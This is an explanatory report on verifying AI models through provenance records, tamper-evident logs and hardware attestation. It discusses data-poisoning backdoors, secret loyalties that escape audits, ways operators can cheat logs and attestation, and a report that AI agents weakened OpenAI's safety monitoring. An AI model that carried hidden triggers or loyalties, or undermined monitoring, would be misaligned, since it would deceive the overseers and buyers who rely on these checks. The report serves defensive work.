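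These records are useless unless someone checks them before deployment. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every model must pass before it enters an organisation's training or production systems. The gate verifies the signatures, compares the hashes, scans the files for malicious code and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the model tries to contact an outside server during a sandbox run, the gate can block it.

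Tan and colleagues have published a plan for testing the gate but no results yet. They assume that the organisation's systems can enforce the gate's decisions and keep reliable logs, but not that suppliers will provide signed records. Their design quarantines models that have too little evidence. Few signed records are in circulation, so staff could end up deciding most cases by hand, and a busy team might start approving them by habit.

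### Why buyers cannot check by training again

A buyer of ordinary software can avoid trusting the signer by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. If the developer has made the build reproducible, any difference is evidence of tampering.

Training a large model twice normally produces two different sets of weights, even with the same data, code and settings. One reason is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs may add long lists of numbers in a different order on each run, and the differences grow over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that a mismatched hash after retraining proves nothing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, an auditor therefore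 cannot be sure that a given set of weights came from a given set of inputs.

Cleaning data, converting file formats and quantising are easier to check. They often give the same output every time, so an auditor can repeat them and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend doing this wherever possible, which would leave only the training itself to take on trust. Researchers are also trying to make training repeatable, or to work out how much the results should differ when the same training is run honestly twice, but neither approach works yet for the largest models.

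An alternative is to save evidence during the training run. Banerjee and Aarne describe an audit trail that could include the weights before and after each step, the batch of data and the random seed. They expect it to create major storage problems. For example, a model with 5 trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, so saving the weights after each of 100,000 steps would take about a million terabytes. Saving only the hashes would take almost no space, but an auditor can't examine a model from its hash. There is also no approved hash to compare with partway through training, since the weights are supposed to change at every step.

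This leaves the signer as the weak point. An attacker who controls the training cluster can add poisoned data or alter the weights, and the cluster will then sign a record that passes every check. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto move trust from the model to whoever signs the record, rather than removing the need for it. This still helps, because one signing service is easier to guard than every disk, network and website that a model passes through, but a buyer should ask who runs the service.

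### How little poison it takes

An attacker may not need access to the cluster to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested how many planted documents this takes. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

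Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison.

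A provenance record would not have exposed this, because the developer would have hashed the dataset with the 250 documents already in it.

Developers do filter their training data. Banerjee and Aarne work out how good a filter would have to be, measuring text in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes:

1. The attacker needs 250 documents to get through. At 1,150 tokens each, that is 287,500 tokens.
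2. The filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, so one token in 1,000 survives. The attacker has to plant 287.5 million.
3. A model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, sees 100 trillion tokens.
4. The planted text is 287.5 million divided by 100 trillion, or about 0.00029% of the total.

If the filter catches only 99%, the attacker needs a tenth as much.

Banerjee and Aarne take this to show that even extraordinarily accurate filters fall short. But the percentage makes the attack look easier than it is, because the filter raises the number of documents the attacker needs from 250 to 250,000. That might deter a lone prankster, but it would not deter a state or an experienced spammer.

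The calculation assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any Souly and colleagues tested. That number comes from an attack that only produces gibberish, and subtler behaviour may need more examples. The calculation also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch each poisoned document, but an attacker who had studied the filter could write text that nearly always passes.

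Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes good text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A filter that wrongly rejected 1% of clean text would throw away a trillion tokens, roughly 3,500 for every poisoned token it caught. Document length matters much less. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens, which raises the attacker's total to 420 million.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

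Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a triggered behaviour that is harder to recognise than gibberish. They trained models of up to 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician's interests in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. They then looked for the loyalty by questioning the models and by inspecting the training data.

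Questioning mostly failed. When the testers didn't know whom the model served, none of the five scripted methods exposed the loyalty in any model, even if the testers knew what circumstances would activate it. An automated auditing agent did no better. When testers knew the politician's name, the best success rate among the scripted methods was 17%. An insurer testing a model before buying it would not normally have a name to start from.

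Inspecting the data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model read 100 random training conversations from each dataset and rate how concerning they were. In the dataset where one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. Where about one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are very small, but finding even one poisoned conversation would be enough to start an investigation.

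The result applies best to fine-tuning, where datasets are small enough to read and poison may make up a noticeable share. In the 13-billion-parameter experiment by Souly and colleagues, a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly have contained no poison. Lamerton and Roger also warn that an attacker could disguise the data. Banerjee and Aarne cite work in which poisoned datasets escaped detection even when defenders knew exactly what the attack was meant to achieve.

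Inspection therefore has to happen where the data is held, usually at the developer. Once an inspector finds a problem in a dataset, the developer can use provenance records to look up which runs used it and which later models descend from those runs. Withdrawing those models is harder. Safronov and colleagues say that developers need a way to revoke the signatures on a poisoned dataset and rebuild the chain that depended on it, but they leave the method to future work.

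## How can a log be kept so that later changes to it show?

Later changes to a log show if each new entry is mathematically tied to all the earlier ones and people other than the log's operator keep copies of the result. AI models need such a log because staff continue to load new weights, rewrite the system prompt and adjust the filters after training ends. An ordinary log is a text file or database table, so an administrator who makes an unauthorised change to a model can usually delete the line that recorded it.

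### Chaining the entries

The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which the software hashes each new entry together with the previous hash. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the rule as

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

A toy version needs a hash that depends on order. This one multiplies the current chain value by 3 and the new entry by 7, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts at 0. The first entry below is 12, so the chain value becomes 3 × 0 + 7 × 12 = 84. The second is 45, so the sum is 3 × 84 + 7 × 45 = 567 and the chain value becomes 67.

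| No. | Event | Hash of the entry | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two managers approve version 2.1 | 12 | 84 |
| 2 | The server loads version 2.1 | 45 | 67 |
| 3 | The weekly safety test passes | 31 | 18 |
| 4 | An engineer rewrites the system prompt | 26 | 36 |
| 5 | An administrator copies the weights | 50 | 58 |
| 6 | Two managers approve a new filter | 64 | 22 |
| 7 | The server loads the new filter | 19 | 99 |
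| 8 | The weekly safety test fails | 71 | 94 |

Suppose the engineer later rewords entry 4 to describe a corrected typo, which changes its hash from 26 to 27. The chain value after entry 4 becomes 43, and the final value changes from 94 to 61. Anyone who wrote down the original final value can tell that the log has changed.

In practice, logs often store hashes instead of full details, partly because an entry's length alone can reveal information. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives the example of a medical log, where a large record may indicate imaging data. Kao's design therefore gives all entries the same number of fixed-length fields before chaining them.

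### Keys that the machine erases

If nobody wrote down 94, the engineer can recompute the chain from entry 4 onwards and leave no trace. Secret keys make this harder. For each entry, the machine uses a key to compute a tag that nobody can produce without that key. It then hashes the key to get the next key, Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), and erases the old one.

An auditor keeps a copy of the first key somewhere else, derives the later keys from it by hashing, and checks every tag. An intruder who breaks in after entry 6 finds only K₇. Hashes can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover K₄, which is needed to make a valid tag for a reworded entry 4. The cryptographers Schneier and Kelsey described logs of this kind in 1999.

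The protection covers only what the machine wrote before the break-in. After that, the intruder has the current key and can add false entries. The intruder can also delete the last few entries without being noticed, because a log with its last entries removed looks the same as one that ended earlier.

Erasing keys also doesn't protect against a dishonest operator, who could secretly keep the first key and rewrite everything. Crosby and Wallach therefore distrust the operator from the beginning and require it to keep proving to auditors that it has only added to the log. Distrusting the operator seems right for a buyer, since the company that runs the model would normally run the log too.

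### A tree of eight entries

With a hash chain, the operator has to send an auditor every entry between the one in question and the latest chain value. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs of results, until one number remains. The same eight entries and the same toy hash give:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Root | 38 |
| Groups of four | 78 (entries 1–4), 72 (entries 5–8) |
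| Pairs | 51, 75, 98, 54 |
| Entries | 12, 45, 31, 26, 50, 64, 19, 71 |

For instance, entries 1 and 2 give 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so the value for the first pair is 51. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. An auditor only has to store this signed tree head, also called a checkpoint.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the description of entry 4 is genuine. The operator sends the entry and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the three hashes 31, 51 and 72. The auditor then does the following:

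1. Hash the entry itself, which gives 26.
2. Combine 31 and 26: 3 × 31 + 7 × 26 = 275, so the result is 75.
3. Combine 51 and 75: 153 + 525 = 678, so the result is 78.
4. Combine 78 and 72: 234 + 504 = 738, so the result is 38, which matches the signed root.

With the reworded entry, step 1 gives 27 and the later steps give 82, 27 and finally 85. The check fails.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown between two tree heads. An auditor who kept the root from when the log had six entries, 20, asks for a proof that the eight-entry log contains the same first six entries. The operator sends 78 (for entries 1–4), 98 (for entries 5 and 6) and 54 (for entries 7 and 8). The auditor combines 78 and 98 to get the old root, 20. Then the auditor combines 98 and 54 to get 72, and 78 and 72 to get the new root, 38.

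If the operator had reworded entry 4 in between, the new tree would need 27 where the old one needed 78, and no single value would satisfy both checks. (With two-digit hashes a cheat could find numbers that happen to work. With real ones this is infeasible.)

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a tree like this for public logs of website certificates, and Sigstore's log of signings uses the same structure. The specification also requires the software to put a 0 in front of an entry before hashing it and a 1 in front of a pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, an attacker could present the pair "31, 26" as the text of an entry, since both would have the hash 75.

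### Eighty million entries

The saving is small for eight entries but very large for a long log. Crosby and Wallach tested their tree on 80 million entries, which they made by replaying four million events from their department's servers 20 times. Building a tree that size takes 80 million hashes for the entries and another 79,999,999 to join them.

An auditor needs 40 million hashes on average to check a randomly chosen entry in a hash chain of that length, or 800 megabytes at 20 bytes per hash. A hash tree for the same log needs 27 levels of pairing, because 26 levels hold only about 67 million entries. An inclusion proof therefore needs at most 27 hashes, or 540 bytes.

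The proofs that Crosby and Wallach measured averaged 3,100 bytes, several times more than this. Their tree stores 20 bytes of searchable labels next to each hash, and each proof also includes the path to the newest entry. A proof can therefore contain up to 54 nodes of 40 bytes, or 2,160 bytes, and the rest is presumably the entry itself and formatting. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a plainer tree for recording what AI agents do on a personal computer. Its proofs took 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which equals 14 hashes of 32 bytes.

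Auditors can save more work by checking only a random sample of tree heads. Crosby and Wallach argue that sampling would almost certainly catch an operator who tampers regularly. But a single edit to a system prompt can do all the damage an attacker wants, and an auditor who checks 1% of tree heads will probably miss it. Because a log of model changes is short, auditors can check it in full.

### One log for the auditor, another for the customer

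An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. Suppose the auditor receives the true log, with root 38, and the insurer receives the one with the reworded entry 4, with root 85. The operator signs both roots. Each reader gets valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither has reason to suspect a problem. If they compare tree heads, they will have the operator's signatures on two different roots for the same log at eight entries, which proves fraud.

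Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can give different clients inconsistent views, and conclude that each log has to be treated as a trusted third party. Kao proves a property called non-equivocation, but this means only that two different sequences of entries can't share a final chain value. An operator can still give two customers different final values.

The remedy is for outsiders to compare the tree heads they have received. In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients pass each signed tree head to auditors as soon as they get it, and at least one auditor has to be honest. Many newer logs use witnesses, which are independent servers that store the latest tree head they have received. A witness adds its own signature to a new tree head only if the operator provides a valid consistency proof. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines this signature as a dated statement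 about the largest consistent tree that the witness has observed for that log.

Suppose the auditor and the insurer both accept a tree head only if at least three of the same five witnesses have signed it. Two conflicting tree heads need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness will refuse to do. The operator could therefore get both signed with the help of one dishonest witness. Requiring four signatures would raise that number to three, but the log would halt whenever two witnesses were offline. If the auditor and the insurer had no witnesses in common, the operator could show each of them a different tree.

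Witnesses check only that new entries were added to the log without changing earlier ones. They would sign a tree head even if one of those entries recorded an engineer rewriting the system prompt, so someone still has to read the entries to judge whether the recorded changes were acceptable.

A public blockchain can take the place of witnesses. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish one hash for every 100 actions of an AI agent, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 actions. They see the main benefit in disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust. An insurer and its supplier can agree on witnesses in advance, so they don't seem to need a blockchain. A blockchain also would not force the operator to hand over the log entries, since only the hashes are public.

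### Events missing from the log

Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their full system detected every edited, deleted, reordered or forked log in their tests, with no false alarms. This is unsurprising, since the mathematics is designed to catch those attacks. They state that completeness is not a goal. If an action never reaches the recorder, the log will still pass every check.

Grok's published prompts are on GitHub, which keeps the history of edits as a chain of hashes. Anyone with an earlier copy could have detected a rewritten history. But the faulty sentence from July 2025 was never recorded in that history, so checking the hashes could not have revealed it.

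In Certificate Transparency, Laurie and colleagues intend browsers to eventually refuse any website certificate that is missing from the logs, which would force the companies that issue certificates to log them. An inference provider could apply the same rule to models by having its servers load a weight file or system prompt only if it comes with an inclusion proof, which shows that its approval is in the log. An unlogged change would then have no effect unless the attacker had also altered the servers' software.

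Other events disappear because the machine never finishes saving them. When a program writes to a log, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before writing it to disk, and a crash in that interval erases it. Attackers can exploit a similar delay by flooding a machine with activity so that its logging falls behind, then removing the evidence before the software has protected it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logging system designed for such conditions, and reports performance 10 to 25 times better under heavy stress, with almost no lost data.

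### Receipts for saved decisions

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, tackles the problem of crashes by asking when software may truthfully tell a caller that a record exists. The prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, sits in front of an AI system and decides whether a request complies with a policy. For each request it does the following:

1. It applies the policy and gives the decision the next number in sequence.
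2. It adds a record to the log, with hashes in place of the raw prompt.
3. It waits for the disk to confirm the write, if the operator has chosen a setting that requires this.
4. It returns the decision with a signed receipt that includes the record's number and hash, and whether the disk had confirmed the write.

The software numbers the records in sequence. If a write fails, the software stops, because skipping a number would leave a gap. After a crash, the software discards a half-written final record, but it refuses to start if a complete record is damaged or a number is missing. A separate program groups the records into Merkle trees and signs each tree's root, which is linked to the one before.

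A client who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record and an inclusion proof, which the operator can't produce if it has deleted the record. A client who throws the receipt away loses this protection.

Beshane timed the prototype on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| What the software did before answering | Median delay | Requests per second |
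|---|---|---|
| Decided, without keeping a record | 0.0009 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Wrote a signed record, without waiting for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Waited for the disk to save the record's data | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Waited for the disk to save the data and file details | 16.0 ms | 244 |

Waiting for the disk cut the number of requests handled per second by a factor of more than 110. Extra threads didn't help, because the software saves one record at a time to keep them in order. The median delay rose from about 4 milliseconds with one thread to 32 with eight, while the total stayed near 243 requests per second. Signing a Merkle tree of 100,000 records took only 97 milliseconds, so the tree takes little time by comparison.

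A 16-millisecond delay would be hard to notice when a language model may take seconds to answer. The limit of 240 requests per second matters more, since it caps one log at about 21 million requests a day. Saving several records with each disk write, as many databases do, would probably raise the limit, but Beshane did not test this. A log of changes to a model might gain only a few dozen entries a day, so its operator has no good reason to skip the wait for the disk.

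These measurements come from one prototype on one machine, with a simple text-matching rule as the policy. Beshane deserves some credit for admitting that the released prototype of the earlier version did not reproduce the performance reported in the first paper. Beshane says this one was rebuilt so that its claims could be tested.

According to Beshane, a receipt does not prove that a model ran, or which one. The calling software supplies the model's name, and the log records it even if it is wrong. The operator could also restore an older copy of the whole log or maintain two versions, and only an outside witness or a client with a later receipt would find out. Both the receipts and the witness signatures in *tlog cosignature* use Ed25519, one of the signature schemes that came into doubt in December 2026, so both may soon need a different scheme.

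### What a model governance log should hold

A governance log should let an investigator work out which model was running at a given time, who put it there and what they knew about it. This requires entries for at least these events:

| Event | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|
| Change to the weights | Hashes of the old and new files and of the provenance record |
| Deployment | Signatures of at least two approvers, the tests they relied on and the behaviour they expected |
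| Change to a system prompt or safety filter | Hashes of the old and new versions, who made the change and who approved it |
| Change to a training-data filter | The same, plus the result of a test with planted bad data |
| Test | Hash of the model, version of the test and the result, including failures |
| Access to the weights | Who or what read or copied them, when and for what purpose |
| Check of the running model | Hash of the loaded file and the approved hash |

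Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorise each deployment and someone independent to confirm that the deployed model is the authorised one. They would log who approved the deployment, what tests were run and how the model was meant to behave. They also suggest occasionally planting known malicious samples in the training data. If a filter misses them, someone may have tampered with the filter.

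Banerjee and Aarne concentrate on weights and training data. The Grok incidents are a good reason to treat system prompts with the same care.

Approvals should carry each approver's own digital signature. An administrator can type two managers' names into a log but can't sign for them without their keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the signature also cover the specific action approved, so that nobody can reuse the approval for another action.

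When an AI agent makes the change, an investigator needs to know more. Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight things about each action: what the agent proposed, which rules the system checked, whether a human approved, what actually ran, what changed, what information the agent had read, which version of its software was running, and who had delegated the task. They leave out the agent's written reasoning, partly because its form varies between models and some providers forbid customers to log it.

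Hashing can keep a system prompt private, as it does for the training settings in a provenance record, but it doesn't hide short answers well. If a field can hold only "approved" or "rejected", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the field before hashing prevents this.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires much less than this. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events", and Article 19 requires logs to be kept for at least six months, according to Zhang's summary. Neither article requires hash chains, witnesses or a record of who approved a new model, so a provider could comply with an ordinary text file that its own administrators can edit.

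An amending regulation has also delayed the duties. Zhang, writing in February 2026, expected them to apply from 2 August 2026, but the regulation came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A tool that only summarises insurance claims would probably not count as high-risk.

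The legal minimum of six months is a short time to keep logs as evidence about a model. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne imagine for 2028, a developer takes nine months to discover that its coding agent has a backdoor. A company that kept its logs for only six months would by then have deleted the entries from the first three months.

Companies may have to delete some entries, for example because they contain personal data. Crosby and Wallach show how to do this without breaking the tree. The operator marks the entries it must keep, and the hashes cover the marks, so nobody can remove one undetected. The operator can then replace a group that has no marked entries with a single hash. In the eight-entry log, it could delete entries 1 and 2 and keep only their combined hash, 51. The inclusion proof for entry 4 would still work because it uses 51, not the deleted entries. In one test, deleting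 98% of the entries in a log of four million reduced the tree to 2.29% of its original size.

### Keeping the log out of reach

None of these designs can protect new entries from someone who has full control of the machine that writes them. Zhang notes that such a person could stop the logging program, edit the stored entries and build a new tree. Zhang suggests running the program inside protected hardware and keeping copies of the roots elsewhere. Beshane excludes this attacker from consideration, and Bindschaedler and colleagues promise only to protect entries logged before the break-in.

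In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents had weakened its safety monitoring. The people and agents whose actions a log records must therefore not control it. They may need permission to add entries, but they should not be able to delete them, switch off logging or use the key that signs the tree heads. A separate team should run the log, and witnesses outside the company should receive every tree head. The entries should come from the servers that load the weights and prompts, because an engineer or agent that reports its own actions can leave one out.

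## What can hardware prove about the model that is running?

A chip can prove which program a server had loaded when it started, but not that the program is free of flaws. A careful operator can extend that proof to the model's weights. For a buyer whose model runs on another company's machines, a report signed by the chip is the closest substitute for hashing the weight file in person.

The reports come from trusted execution environments, which Spoczynski and colleagues used for training records. According to Anthropic's design paper on confidential inference, even the operating system cannot read the environment's memory, and nobody can attach a debugger to watch or alter the program inside.

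### One attestation, step by step

Suppose the insurer wants to send claims to a model that an inference provider runs. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes the basic checks for a public agency that uses a language model to score grant applications. Commercial services add an encryption key, and the whole exchange then goes like this:

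1. When the protected machine starts, it hashes each piece of software as it loads and combines the hashes into one number, the measurement.
2. The program inside creates a pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the protected environment.
3. The insurer's software sends a random number, the challenge.
4. The chip signs the measurement, the challenge and the program's public key. The manufacturer has issued a certificate for the chip's signing key.
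5. The insurer's software checks that the signature is valid under the manufacturer's certificate, that the report contains the challenge it just sent, and that the measurement equals the value the insurer has approved.
6. If everything matches, the software encrypts the claims with the public key and sends them.

The toy hash from the log example can produce a measurement. With a starting value of 0, the firmware gives 3 × 0 + 7 × 21 = 147, and the last two digits are 47.

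| Item loaded | Hash of the item | Measurement so far |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 21 | 47 |
| Operating system | 34 | 79 |
| Program that runs the model | 55 | 22 |
| Configuration | 18 | 92 |

The insurer has approved 92 and sends the challenge 37. This example leaves out the encryption key to keep the numbers small. The chip combines the two values, 3 × 92 + 7 × 37 = 535, and keeps the last digit, 5. With the toy private key 7, it computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 14, which is the signature. The insurer computes 14³ = 2,744, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5, so the signature is valid.

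The challenge prevents the provider from reusing an old report. If the next challenge is 38, the combined value is 542, whose last digit is 2, but the old signature still gives 5.

If the provider loads a modified program with the hash 56, the measurement becomes 13. The chip still signs it, because it has no list of approved programs. The insurer can detect the change only by comparing the measurement with the approved value, so it matters where that value came from. Ideally the provider publishes its source code, and the insurer or an independent auditor builds the program and calculates the measurement. If the insurer instead copies the approved value from the provider's website, a match shows only that the server's measurement is the one the provider published.

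The encryption key is meant to ensure that the claims go to the machine that produced the report. Some services have got this wrong. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with the encryption websites use. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from showing the client a genuine server's report while the client encrypted its data to a different machine. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages, among others.

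### Getting the weights into the measurement

The table above has no row for the weights. Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the documentation of a company that runs models in protected environments, explains that weights load from disk after the machine has started, so the processor doesn't measure them. A provider could start the approved program, load any model and still produce a report with the measurement 92.

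The remedy is to put a hash of the weights into something that the machine does measure. Tinfoil (2026) explains how its tool Modelwrap does this:

1. The operator packs the weights and their configuration files into a read-only disk image.
2. Modelwrap builds a Merkle tree over the image and computes its root hash.
3. The operator passes the root hash to the operating system as a start-up setting. The machine measures its start-up settings, so the measurement now depends on the weights.
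4. Whenever the server reads part of the image, the operating system checks that part against the tree and rejects anything that doesn't match.

In the toy example, the root hash would be part of the configuration. A provider that wants to run another model could put that model's root hash in the configuration, which might change the configuration's hash from 18 to 19 and the measurement from 92 to 99. If the provider instead swapped only the files, the measurement would remain 92, but the server would not read the new files.

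The insurer still has to find out which model the root hash belongs to. With an open model, it can download the developer's signed files, pack them in the same way and compare the root hashes. It can't use the root hash of the developer's OMS manifest, because that hash covers a list of files, whereas Tinfoil's covers a disk image. With a secret model, the insurer can only confirm that the hash is the same as last month's, unless the developer or an auditor states which model has that hash.

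Attestation also needs to cover the system prompt, adapters and safety filters. Otherwise, a provider could repeat the Grok incident on a machine with a valid attestation. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service whose public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. This is closer to what a buyer needs than a hash of the weights alone.

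### Confidential GPUs

Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, so a report from the main processor covers only part of the machine. NVIDIA has added protected modes to some of its GPUs. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) lists the H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 among them and describes the loss of speed as modest.

The model developer Cohere sells a service of this kind. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the customer's connection ends inside a protected machine with an attested NVIDIA GPU, and the link between the processor and the GPU is authenticated and encrypted. The cloud company's software can start the machine and direct traffic to it but cannot read the prompts or answers.

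The GPU produces its own attestation, which the buyer doesn't always check. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which a program on the protected machine verifies the GPU, and the model server starts only if the GPU passes. The buyer checks the main processor's report, which covers that program. The buyer doesn't need to check the GPU separately, but a bug in the program could let an unprotected GPU pass without changing the measurement the buyer sees.

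All this depends on the provider using suitable chips. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that confidential GPU attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, AI chips that those companies designed themselves.

### Which services offer it

Apple has made the check automatic for its customers. Its Private Cloud Compute system handles AI requests too demanding for the customer's device. The security blog Unmitigated Risk explains that Apple publishes every production version of the server software in a transparency log, and that a customer's device communicates only with servers whose measurements match the log. Apple has also released a virtual copy of the environment for outside researchers to inspect. Few iPhone owners would compare measurements themselves, so building the comparison into the device is probably the most important part of the design.

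A business that buys access to a model through an API has fewer choices. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, examined four of the largest suppliers. Google and Amazon rented out protected machines but did not offer protected execution through their model APIs, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented a confidential service. In November, OpenAI said that it was testing private inference, according to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. As of late 2026 the options were roughly these:

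| Supplier | What customers could get |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | A confidential inference service with a public attestation policy |
| Cohere | A protected machine with an attested GPU |
| Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Phala, Venice | Models served from protected environments |
| Google | Protected machines to rent, but no protected Gemini API |
| Amazon | Protected environments to rent, but not through its model service, Bedrock |
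| OpenAI | A test of private inference |
| Anthropic | A published design, but no documented service |

Miller estimates that providers using protected hardware carry at most 0.5% of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many inference providers. That would be at most 125 billion of roughly 25 trillion tokens a day.

*Beyond Training* suggests that suppliers could meet a legal requirement for attested inference within two or three years by adapting the protected machines they already rent out. Agreeing on what the attestation should cover may be harder, since a supplier could satisfy a loosely worded rule with a report that leaves out the weights.

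### TRACE and the Weight Custody Manifest

Two standards from the second half of 2026 deal with attestation for AI. One is TRACE, an open standard for verifiable evidence about AI agents while they run. Kovacs (2026) reported in August, in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute and the confidential computing company OPAQUE had developed TRACE and contributed it to the Linux Foundation. Because two major chipmakers back it, TRACE could spare buyers from interpreting a different kind of report from every supplier.

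OPAQUE released the other standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September. It is for developers who let customers run a secret model on the customers' own machines. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says it "protects the model from the customer".

Suppose a developer lets the insurer host its model. The developer encrypts the weights, and the manifest identifies them and lists the measurements of approved server software. The developer and a custodian, which controls the decryption key, sign the policy. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange that follows. The insurer's protected machine asks the custodian's key broker for a challenge and returns an attestation that includes it. The broker checks the signatures, the measurement and whether anyone has revoked the approval. If every check passes, it encrypts the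 decryption key so that only that machine can read it.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique ran the public example twice. The broker released a key for the approved measurement and refused one for a modified server program. These runs tested only the decision rule, because the example uses a placeholder key and synthetic evidence, with no protected hardware and no model. The 91 tests that accompany the standard also use synthetic certificates for the main processor and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs.

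OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. That is better evidence, though it comes from the company that wrote the standard. A developer would still need to test the exact machines it plans to use.

Siddique acknowledges that approved software may not be safe. If the server program can export the weights, so can the attested program. The standard also requires the machine to renew its permission regularly, and to stop serving and erase the key if the permission lapses. Siddique warns that a change of state in the Python software doesn't show that the machine has wiped the key from memory.

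The manifest controls which machines can decrypt a particular set of weights. By itself, it doesn't stop an inference provider from answering a buyer's requests with a cheaper, unencrypted model that needs no key.

### An audit of six systems

Even when a service produces a genuine report, its checks may not cover everything the user needs to verify. *Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, an audit by the computer scientist Daniel Kang's research group, examined six systems for running AI models in protected environments and found nine recurring classes of failure. In *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, Kang (2026) gives three examples in which verification passed without establishing that the service had run the computation the user approved.

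In one class, verification passed even though the model didn't match. This could happen if, for example, the buyer's software checks the program's measurement but nothing ties the program to a particular weight file.

Another class involves unchecked generation settings, such as the randomness of the model's word choice and the maximum length of an answer. If the approved program accepts these settings from outside the protected environment, the provider can make the right model perform badly, or save money by cutting its answers short.

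Other systems lacked evidence that the processor and the GPU had taken part in the same inference. In principle, a provider could present a genuine report from a protected GPU while an unprotected one ran the inference.

The most obvious danger for a buyer is getting the wrong model, but the other failures could also invalidate the buyer's tests. For example, an insurer that tested a model at one setting has no results for that model at a different setting.

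The security company Trail of Bits found similar gaps when it reviewed Meta's system for WhatsApp messages. Eight of the 28 issues it found were severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees. Meta fixed the problems described in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Trail of Bits' first lesson was never to trust data outside the measurement, which applies equally to weights and generation settings.

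In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) followed the attestations behind the AI service Venice. A request to Venice first reached a gateway that Phala ran in a protected environment, then a router and finally a GPU server. The gateway ran a development version of its operating software and built its own program each time it started, partly from stored files. Bednar therefore couldn't compare the gateway's program with the measurement of one fixed, published version.

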